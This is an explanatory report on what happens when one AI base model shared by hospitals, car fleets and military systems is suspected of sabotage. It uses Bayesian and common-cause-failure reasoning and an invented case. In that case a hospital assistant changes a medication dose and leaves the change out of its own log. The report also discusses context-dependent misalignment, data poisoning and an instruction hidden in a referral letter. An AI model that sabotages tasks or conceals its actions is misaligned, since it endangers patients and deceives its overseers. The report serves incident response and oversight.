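# When one AI base model is caught attempting sabotage: the exposure of vehicles, hospitals and defense systems that share it

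## How one AI model comes to run in many industries

A base model is a large, general-purpose AI model that many companies use to build their own products. Few organizations can afford to train one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A hospital-software company, a car maker or a defense contractor will therefore often adapt a model that someone else has trained. The same model can then run in otherwise unrelated products, and a fault in the model can affect all of them. If one product misbehaves in a way that looks deliberate, the people who run the others have to decide whether theirs have the same fault, and they may not know that they share a model.

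### What a base model is, and what customers change in it

Such a model is a network of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The computer stores the strength of each connection as a number, called a weight. When the model gets an example wrong during training, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model does better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and engineers cannot simply read it off the weights. Two copies with the same weights are the same model, even if different companies run them under different product names.

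Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced another name for base models, "foundation models", in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined one as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Much of the training consists of predicting missing words in text, so people don't have to label examples. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common basis for other people's work.

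The simplest way for a company to build on a base model is to write standing instructions for it, connect it to the company's own documents and tools, and sell the result. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company can also fine-tune the model, which changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In this arrangement, the developer supplies the base model and the computing power, and the customer supplies data and expertise.

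Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model has its own weights and may come from a different company, but it learned its answers from the older one. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, mention Alpaca, an open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Fine-tuning and distillation both produce a derived model, and only experiments can settle how much of a fault survives either process.

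### Developer, integrator, operator

The developer trains the base model. The integrator builds it into a product, such as a hospital record system or a car's assistant. The operator, such as a hospital, a company with a vehicle fleet or a military command, runs that product. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

European law divides the roles in nearly the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the three roles in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as model provider, system provider and deployer. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system, while "operator" is a broader term that covers everyone from the product manufacturer to the distributor.

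A company that fine-tunes a model seldom becomes its legal provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used for the original training. The guidelines behind this figure do not bind the courts, but in practice they mean that a fine-tuned model inside a hospital assistant usually still counts legally as the original developer's model.

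Knowledge about an AI system is divided among the organisations that supply and use it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the users shape it further by using it. Each can generally see only the part that it manages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that the operator best knows the consequences of a failure but may not know about failure modes that people further up the chain have already identified. Outsiders also have an incomplete view. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that such documents omit private deals.

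### Five routes to the operator

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists many ways a model can reach the European market, including cloud services, phone apps, physical copies and public repositories. For anyone who wants to stop a model, these fall into five groups that differ in who holds the running copy.

In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's own servers, and the integrator's product sends each request over the internet and gets an answer back. The developer can therefore cut off one customer or all of them without anyone's permission, a power Vipra and Korinek pointed out.

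A cloud marketplace puts another company between a model's developer and its customers. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers other companies' models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and runs. The developer has no access to those accounts, to the logs or to what customers type, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. A customer who tunes a model there gets a private copy from AWS. Because AWS holds the copies, it is the company that can technically stop them, and a developer that wanted the model removed would have to ask AWS to do it. The developer also couldn't search the logs to find out whether the same misbehaviour had occurred at another customer.

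On a closed network, the operator runs the model on its own machines, cut off from the internet. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes a civilian version, a self-contained appliance that an integrator sets up on the customer's premises. The military version has led to a lawsuit. The AI developer Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the models. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see what the model does and has no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

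The government's lawyers argue that Anthropic could disrupt operations by turning off access or pushing harmful updates. Anthropic replies that its staff cannot log in to the military's systems and that updates need the government's approval, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Each side is trying to win its case, so neither account is neutral. If Anthropic's account is right, only the customer can switch off a model on such systems.

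A small enough model can run inside the product itself, such as a phone or a car. Each device then has its own copy, which the device's owner possesses. The manufacturer can usually replace or disable the software with an update, if the device connects and accepts it. The developer of the base model may have no way to reach the device.

Openly published weights are the extreme case, because anyone can download, change and run them. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, free for research and commercial use, as Vipra and Korinek record. Each holder can switch off only their own copy. The developer can take down the download page, but the weights "cannot be recalled once released", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

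A developer can use several of these routes for one model at once. To switch the model off, the developer may then have to run a command on a server for one customer and send a letter to another. Two withdrawals in 2026 give some idea of how long that takes.

### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical. A developer sells one base model to three integrators. A health-software company builds it into an assistant that prepares medication orders, and a hospital runs the assistant through a cloud marketplace. A car maker runs the model on its cars' own computers as part of a driver assistant, and a taxi fleet operates the cars. A defense contractor installs it on a closed military network, where it summarises intelligence reports for a command.

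One evening a hospital pharmacist notices that the assistant has changed a dose a doctor ordered and left the change out of its log of its own actions. The pharmacist stops the order before a nurse gives the drug, so the incident is a near miss, meaning an attempt or malfunction that someone stopped before it did harm. The fleet and the command have never dealt with this hospital, and none of the three copies of the model runs on the developer's servers.

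A sabotage attempt is an action by an AI system that works against its operator's purpose and that, on the evidence, was not an error. If the hospital's assistant had confused milligrams with micrograms and openly logged the wrong dose, that would have been an error, however dangerous. The apparent concealment makes the case look worse, but it does not prove sabotage, because a defective logging tool would leave the same gap. An outsider might also have hidden an instruction in a referral letter that the assistant read and followed, in which case the hostile purpose would be the outsider's.

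Anthropic defines sabotage differently. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, counts even inadvertent tampering as sabotage, but only if it raises the risk of a future catastrophe. It excludes threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. One altered dose in one hospital would probably fall outside that definition, although a fleet manager would want to hear about that kind of event.

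For the fleet and the command, the location of the cause matters more than the label. A shared cause lies in the base model and affects every deployment of it. A local cause, which could be the hospital's fine-tuning, instructions or data, or an intruder's tampering with that one installation, affects only that deployment. Both ordinary errors and attacks can have a shared cause. For example, the base model's weights may handle units of measurement badly. Vipra and Korinek describe data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to influence a model's outputs, and fine-tuned versions may then reproduce the effect. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason.

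A fault in the shared model may not appear in every product, which makes it harder to clear the car by testing it. Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. A model with coherent misaligned goals would act on them across a wide range of ordinary uses, while one with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of interactions. The altered dose could come from weights that all three products share, yet appear only when the model handles drug orders under certain instructions. The car maker's tests would then find nothing, even though the car had the same fault and might never trigger it. Anthropic conceded that its case against context-dependent misalignment was weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the testers happen to try.

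### Where the worry began

In 2021, before the current products existed, Bommasani and colleagues called the growing reliance on a few models "homogenization". They noted that almost all the leading language-processing systems of the day were adapted from one of a handful of models. Any improvement to a base model could benefit everything built on it, but they warned that this arrangement also created "single points of failure". They added that the models' flaws are hard to foresee because their abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them.

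"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" is less clear that flaws pass down than later citations suggest. It says in one place that AI systems "might inherit" the problematic biases of a few models, and in another that adapted models blindly inherit any flaw. The inherited problem discussed there is social bias, which is weak support for the claim that a tendency to sabotage would pass down the same way.

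Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the best models to concentrate among a few companies, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. They warned that downstream models could inherit errors that nobody notices until the products are in use. They also warned that a provider could pull access, which "can be catastrophic" for businesses built on the model. They had in mind a provider shutting out its competitors, but a safety recall that removed the model overnight would leave customers in much the same position. Both warnings were forecasts, and by their own account large-scale economic functions did not yet depend on these models in 2023.

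Sharing one base model also has an advantage. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks are easier to deal with once, in the base model, than separately in every product. A developer that found the cause of the altered dose could in principle repair it for the hospital, the fleet and the command together, provided it could get the repair to copies of the model that others hold.

The two warnings conflict. If faults pass down, the fleet and the command have a reason to stop using the model, but if they have come to depend on it, stopping may hurt more people than the fault would. Is the hospital's discovery also evidence against the car and the summariser? Who has to tell the fleet and the command? Can anyone withdraw the model everywhere without causing more harm than they prevent? Withdrawing the model here means taking it out of use, not just restricting what it may do. (The AI Act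 would call much of this a "recall", and keeps "withdrawal" for stopping a system before it reaches the market.) Much depends on the fallback, which is whatever the operator uses once the model is gone, whether another model, older software or people. Another model is a poor fallback if the two have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

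A search of the public record up to October 2026 found no case of a shared model being caught deliberately sabotaging a hospital, a vehicle or a defense system. The evidence on all three questions is therefore indirect and comes from observed deployments, probability theory, controlled experiments, incidents in other settings, legal texts, and the few times a widely used model has become unavailable.

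## Where the same models run, and how their operators could be found

By late 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were in both passenger cars and US military systems, and OpenAI's were also in hospitals. One developer could therefore plausibly have customers like the invented hospital, taxi fleet and command. The invented products are less typical, since most real ones write, summarise or answer questions, and very few steer a vehicle or set a dose.

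### Defense

The Pentagon announces many of its AI suppliers, and its public quarrel with Anthropic revealed more details. Its general-purpose AI site, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

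The work on GenAI.mil is mostly paperwork. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists tasks such as summarising policy documents, reviewing procurement contracts and generating compliance checklists. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suggests Grok for market research and supply chain management. The department counts more than 1.7 million GenAI.mil users so far, out of over 3 million personnel.

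These users have also built more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the site, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Many of these are probably saved instructions for a chatbot. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that one official complained in September 2026 of being unable to build agents there or connect the site to an inbox. Other agents do substantial work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

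The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is closer to combat. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon removed that model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users had tried ChatGPT and Grok.

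Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list in October. He said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers choose the model themselves (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had an interest in making the switch from Anthropic's AI look complete. The same month, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

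Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. With several models available, a fault in one should affect fewer users at once. But if users can switch models, a list of organisations with access to Maven is no longer enough to identify those that use GPT.

Less information is public about classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon approved eight companies to put their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data. Some were still finalising contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The article also mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the government's ban. So a list of military deployments compiled from announcements may include models that are not yet installed and omit some that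 are running.

### Hospitals and cars

Hospitals use general-purpose models mostly for text. In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, announced that they would add OpenAI's models to Epic's software, with early uses including drafting replies to patients' messages. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a set of open-weight models for medical text and images, and told developers to validate them before any clinical use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, with uses such as preparing requests for insurers' approval. These announcements do not show how many hospitals use the products or for what.

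AI medical devices are a separate and older group. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, has authorised at least 1,357 of them, according to a Reuters investigation. Most are probably narrow models trained for one task, such as finding tumours in scans, and so would not be affected by a fault in GPT or Gemini. Reuters describes the usual technology that way but gives no count by type. The dates support this inference, because the total has doubled since the end of 2022, which means about half the devices were authorised before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it.

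In cars, general-purpose models usually power the voice assistant. Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that its assistant would send ChatGPT the questions it could not answer itself, and that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla put Grok into its cars in July 2025. Tesla stated in the release notes that Grok did not issue commands to the car, but an update that December let it set navigation destinations. Google announced in 2025 that it would bring Gemini to cars that run Google software.

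In 2024, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described EMMA, a driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images and a route instruction, much as a chatbot takes in a prompt, and returns the path the car should follow. Waymo presented EMMA as research and listed serious limits: the model could process only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

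In December 2025 Waymo went further, writing in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* that its driving system has a component, trained using Gemini, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Other components process the sensor data and check the planned path. "Trained using" could mean fine-tuning or distillation, and either would make the component a derived model. Of the vehicle products described here, it is the closest to the driver assistant in the invented case.

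The table lists the main deployments. An asterisk marks a model family that appears in more than one sector.

| Model family | Sector | Product | Function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI)* | Defense | ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Planning, policy and logistics documents | Vincent |
| GPT* | Defense | Maven | Support for Maven users; exact tasks not public | Vincent |
| GPT* | Hospitals | Epic record system | Draft replies to patients | Microsoft and Epic |
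| GPT* | Hospitals | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Clinical and office text | OpenAI |
| GPT* | Vehicles | Volkswagen's assistant | Answers to general questions | Volkswagen |
| Gemini (Google)* | Defense | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Chat and search with documents | Department of War |
| Gemini* | Vehicles | Assistant in cars with Google software | Conversation and navigation | Google |
| Gemini* | Vehicles | EMMA (research) | Path planning from camera images | Waymo |
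| Gemini, derived model* | Vehicles | Component of Waymo's driving system | Interpretation of rare road scenes | Waymo |
| Grok (xAI)* | Defense | GenAI.mil | Market research, supply chains | Department of War |
| Grok* | Defense | Maven | Support for Maven users; exact tasks not public | Vincent |
| Grok* | Vehicles | Tesla's assistant | Conversation and navigation | Tesla |
| Claude (Anthropic)* | Defense, until 2026 | Maven | Target ranking, legal drafts | Military Times |
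| Claude* | Hospitals | Claude for Healthcare | Insurance and office work | Anthropic |
| Nemotron (Nvidia, open weights) | Defense | Applications built by Pentagon users | Varies with the user | Stan |
| MedGemma (Google, open weights) | Hospitals | Starting point for other developers | Medical text and images | Google |

The asterisks overstate how much these products share. "GPT" and "Gemini" are families of models, and their developers replace the weights several times a year. The ChatGPT model that Volkswagen adopted in 2024 is not the one that the Pentagon adopted in 2026. Companies seldom publish the exact version a product uses, so outsiders can establish that two products have the same supplier but usually not that they have the same weights. The table also omits unannounced deployments, so readers can't use it to estimate how many operators run any one model.

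### Advice and control

A model's use is advisory when a person decides what to do with its output, and controlling when the output operates equipment, such as a steering wheel or an infusion pump, without a person deciding each time.

In March 2026, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, indicated that Claude's military work was advisory. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to "effectors", the military's word for weapons and anything else that produces a real-world effect.

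Military Times gives a less reassuring account of the same model in Maven, where Claude ranked targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The two accounts are compatible, because ranking targets does not launch a strike. But a commander with a thousand targets to get through will probably rely heavily on the ranking.

Judging by Sankar's own figures, people may have little time to check each strike. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may review the plan afterwards, and Sankar was praising his company's product, so the figure is only a rough guide. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials complain that the systems largely performed as programmed,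 but the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026 shows how wrong information can pass through human review. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. According to a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to that database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target and remained highly confident in the old classification.

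None of this is evidence of a fault in Claude, let alone sabotage. Some military staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Palantir says that its software was not at fault and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. The case is relevant because several layers of reviewers shared one wrong premise. Reviewers would be in much the same position if a model deliberately left a fact out of a summary they all worked from. They can protect against bad advice only if they have an independent way to check it and the time to do so.

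The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, is a possible medical example from a narrow model. Reuters found that after its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position. The reports cannot establish the cause, and the company that now owns the system denies any link to the AI. TruDi only advises the surgeon, who holds the instrument but can't see directly whether the position on the screen is right.

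Some uses are hard to classify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that, in a Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms, OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not fly the drones or choose targets. A deliberate mistranslation would still change what the drones do unless the commander saw the instruction first. xAI, by contrast, is working on the whole project alongside Musk's SpaceX, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defense officials wanted generative AI limited to translating commands. Because the project is a competition, it doesn't show that any model controls a drone in service.

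On the public evidence, one shared model creates much less exposure to sudden physical harm than the table's length suggests. Of the entries in regular use, only Waymo's component contributes directly to moving a machine, and it works alongside other components. If GPT or Grok tended to sabotage, it could not, on its own, use the products listed here to crash a fleet of cars or fire a missile.

The exposure to bad advice is far larger. It reaches more than a million military users, an unknown number of hospitals, and targeting staff who may have seconds to check each item. Bad advice would also be harder to notice, because a misleading summary may leave only a decision that somebody else later regrets, without the wreck and sensor log that a swerving car leaves. The classified uses could change this assessment, as could any software update that moves a product from advice to control.

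### Tracing the operators of one model

If investigators traced the hospital's altered dose to the base model and wanted to identify every operator running it, they would start with the developer's customer records. If the weights are on the developer's own servers, its billing accounts show who pays, and its logs can show which version answered each request.

Customer records usually identify only the next company in the chain. The model behind an assistant in a hospital record system may pass from its developer to a cloud company, then to the maker of the record system, then to the hospital. To find the hospital, the developer would have to ask the cloud company, which would have to ask the software maker. Each might hesitate to share its customer list, particularly with a supplier that could become a competitor.

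Tracing operators through customer records stops sooner on a closed network. A supplier to GenAI.mil has one customer in its records, the Pentagon, which has 1.7 million users and 100,000 custom agents. Only the Pentagon could work out which of those agents prepare anything important. Open-weight models may have no customer records. A download page can count downloads, but it can't identify someone who got a copy from a colleague.

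Operators could check for the model themselves if they knew what their products contained. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with the supplier and version of each. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet to provide one. The lack of such lists made it harder to respond to a flaw that researchers found in 2021 in Log4j, a free piece of software inside thousands of products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that no customer list for Log4j existed, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw.

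An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, to cover models and training data. CycloneDX, a widely used format for these lists, has had fields for machine-learning models since 2023 and can record what a component was derived from. In principle, a hospital could search its lists for one base model and find every product derived from it within minutes.

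A component list helps find a model's operators only if it includes the model and identifies it correctly. A product that sends requests to a model on someone else's server contains no copy of the model, so a list of installed components can miss it. A developer can also change the weights without changing the product name, which makes earlier lists wrong. And a model's name doesn't always show which base model it came from. Nvidia built some Nemotron models on Meta's Llama and trained others itself, so an operator would need to know the exact version to tell whether a fault in Llama was relevant to it.

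Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to integrators, the companies that build the models into products. It covers what the model can and can't do, its release date, architecture and licence, and the technical requirements for integrating it. A car maker in Europe should therefore know whose model it has bought. But the duty doesn't require the car maker to tell the developer which fleets operate the cars, and the developer doesn't have to publish a list of integrators. Most free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

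### Testing a model's ancestry

When records are missing or someone has an interest in hiding which base model a system uses, a statistical test can help identify it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents one that needs no access to the weights. It relies on a derived model's tendency to give many of the same answers as its parent.

The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected descendant and records how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. Any two language models will agree on easy cases, such as the last word of a famous phrase, so the tester also measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with unrelated models. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, the tester reports a family link.

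On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links (its recall). If 200 products contained a derived model, a test with that recall would miss 20 to 40 of them.

The precision could be much lower in a search across whole industries, because true descendants would be rarer there. Take an invented search of 10,000 products, of which 100 contain a descendant of the suspect model. A test that finds 85 percent of real links would catch 85 of them. If it also wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the other 9,900 products, it would raise 99 false alarms, and fewer than half of its 184 hits would be correct:

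85 / (85 + 99) ≈ 46%

So a positive result would be a good reason to ask a supplier questions but a poor reason to shut down a hospital system.

The models in the experiment were also far smaller than the largest commercial models, with at most 4 billion weights. A real product adds standing instructions, filters and documents that change the answers. Many products don't let outsiders send arbitrary prompts, and nobody outside the Pentagon can query a model on its classified networks. The test therefore works best when an integrator or operator cooperates but its supplier will not say which model it used.

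### What finance does, and whether any register covers all three sectors

European banks and insurers already keep a record similar to the one that the hospital, the fleet and the command lack. Since January 2025, Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep an up-to-date register of all their contracts for outside technology services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. Supervisors can demand the full register.

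For services that support critical functions, the standard forms also cover important subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the service, whether it has an exit plan, and what would happen if the service stopped. Any operator would face these questions if it had to withdraw a base model.

Because the forms are standardised, supervisors can combine thousands of registers and see which suppliers many firms depend on. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities used this information to designate 19 technology providers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Investigators would need a similar search after the hospital's discovery, but DORA's registers record suppliers and services rather than models. A bank that uses an assistant from a software company may list that company and its cloud host without recording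 which base model the assistant uses. Adding the model's name and version to the forms would be a modest change, though firms would have to update the entry each time a developer replaced the weights.

No public register appears to cover vehicles, hospitals and defense together. The FDA's list of AI devices does not identify base models, although the agency has said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain one. The list also leaves out most AI office assistants, because they aren't medical devices. The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems, but the 2024 text does not require registration of AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device or a car. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, including those in veterans' hospitals, but the Pentagon is exempt.

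A register that included defense systems could hardly be public, since it would show an adversary which model to attack. It might not need to be public, because a trusted body could hold entries from all three sectors in confidence and contact the operators of a suspect model without telling them about one another. That body would first need the authority to collect the entries, and the Pentagon would have to agree to supply its own.

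## What probability theory says about one caught attempt

Once the taxi fleet's operators and the military command hear about the altered dose, they have to decide how much to suspect their own copies of the model. Probability theory can't give them a figure without a starting estimate, and nobody has records of enough sabotage attempts to make a good one. The theory can still show how much each new finding should change the estimate, which is far more for some findings than for others.

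### From one hospital to a shared cause

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. With two competing explanations, it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of shared to local cause, after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the cause is shared / chance of the evidence if it is local)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both explanations equally well, so the odds don't change.

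Take some invented numbers. Before the incident, an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the base model has a fault that could lead to sabotage at the hospital, and a 4% chance that something in the hospital's own installation could. The local explanation starts ahead because the installation has its own instructions, documents and fine-tuning, any of which could be at fault, and because the base model has run elsewhere without known trouble. Suppose the attempt was equally likely under either cause. The odds are then still 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of a shared cause:

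1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Suspicion of the base model has risen from 1% to 20%, even though the attempt doesn't favour either explanation. Before the attempt, the likeliest possibility by far was that nothing was wrong, and the attempt has eliminated it. (The sum ignores the small chance that both causes were present.)

Engineers now give the same task to the base model without the hospital's fine-tuning or instructions, and it again changes the dose and leaves the change out of its log. If that result is 12 times as likely under a shared cause as under a local one, the odds of a shared cause become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

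The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. An analyst who gave the base model a 0.1% chance of such a fault, and kept the 4% chance of a local cause, would raise the 0.1% to about 2% after the attempt and 23% after the engineers' test. Two sensible people with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether to stop the taxis.

The chance that any one taxi does something dangerous may be much lower than the 75% chance that the base model has the fault. The car maker may use a derived model, and the fault may not have survived the extra training. If it had a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that the cars have it is 37.5%. If a car with the fault then had a 20% chance of acting on it within a year, the chance for any one car would be 7.5% over that year. Experiments on derived models give some idea of the chance that the fault survives. The chance that a car acts on it is harder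 to estimate, because it depends on how often the cars meet whatever triggers the behaviour.

### Which checks are worth the most

A check is valuable when its result is more likely under one explanation than the other. If a second operator found the same concealment in a product that shares only the weights with the hospital's, that would be very strong evidence of a shared cause. If this finding were 100 times more likely under a shared cause, it alone would raise the probability of a shared cause from 20% to 96%.

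The strongest evidence in the other direction would be a local cause. Suppose investigators find a hidden instruction in a referral letter, and the behaviour stops when they remove the letter and returns when they put it back. The fleet's operators and the military command would still want to know, since a base model that follows a stranger's instructions in a hospital letter may also follow them in text it reads elsewhere.

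Engineers can also run the hospital's instructions and documents on an unrelated model. If that model changes the dose too, the instructions or documents are the more likely cause, though measurements show that models from different developers share some mistakes.

The seriousness of the near miss is poor evidence about its cause. A lethal dose is more alarming than a harmless one, but there's no obvious reason it would be more likely to come from the base model.

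Failure to reproduce the behaviour is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how likely the test was to trigger the fault if the fault was there. The table compares a fault that appears in most settings with one that appears only in a narrow context, again using invented probabilities.

| Fault | Result in the base model | Chance of the result if shared | Chance if local | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shared cause, starting from 20% |
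|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in most settings | Behaviour returns | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Appears in most settings | Behaviour does not return | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 10% |
| Needs a narrow context | Behaviour returns | 6% | 0.5% | 12 | 75% |
| Needs a narrow context | Behaviour does not return | 94% | 99.5% | 0.94 | 19% |

Reproducing the attempt is equally informative whether the suspected fault appears in most settings or only in particular contexts. Failing to reproduce it halves the suspicion of a fault that appears in most settings but barely lowers the suspicion of a context-dependent one, which the test would probably have missed anyway.

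More tests help if they differ from one another. If fifty tests in properly different settings all failed to reproduce the context-dependent fault, the chance of a shared cause would fall to about 1.4%. If the fifty tests instead used nearly the same prompt and all failed to reproduce it, the chance would stay close to 19%, since a trigger missing from one run would be missing from all of them.

The engineers also have to decide how much of the hospital's setup to include in the test. If they keep its documents, they may carry over a local cause, such as the referral letter, and wrongly blame the base model, but if they remove everything, they may lose the context that triggers a shared fault. They should start with the full hospital setup and remove one element at a time. This takes longer, and the fleet's operators have to decide what to do in the meantime.

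### What engineers assume after one failure

Reliability engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants. A plant may have two emergency pumps in case one fails, but the second is little help if the same mistake disables both. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen split such a failure into a root cause, which is the basic defect, and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that defect, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or procedures.

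Shared weights are an obvious coupling factor for the hospital, the fleet and the command, but there can be others. If the health-software company wrote a bad standing instruction and sent it to all its customers, every hospital using the product could have the fault, but the taxis would not. Classifying causes only as "shared" or "local" leaves out this middle case, so investigators would need to determine which deployments, perhaps one integrator's customers, share the suspected cause.

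The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on the shared part. It divides a component's failure rate, λ, into independent failures and common-cause failures. Beta is the common-cause share:

β = common-cause failure rate / total failure rate

Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000. With a beta of 10%, a shared cause disables both once in 1,000, and independent double failures add a little more. Both pumps then fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to a hospital whose fallback is a second product built on the same base model.

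Beta can also be read as the chance that a failure has a shared cause, given that one component has failed. The 20% in the hospital case is the same kind of quantity, and it is high by engineering standards. According to lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the equipment. The values are lower for components that are physically separated and diverse in design. A hospital and a taxi are physically separated, but if they run the same weights, they have no diversity in the part under suspicion. The slides also report criticism that the checklist's scores look somewhat arbitrary, so its range doesn't prove that 20% is too high for AI.

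Nuclear regulators have to reason this way after real failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its method in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* (2018). When a plant operator's poor practice causes one component to fail, the agency's analysts raise the estimated chance that similar backup components would fail too, even if inspectors have not seen the same defect in the backups.

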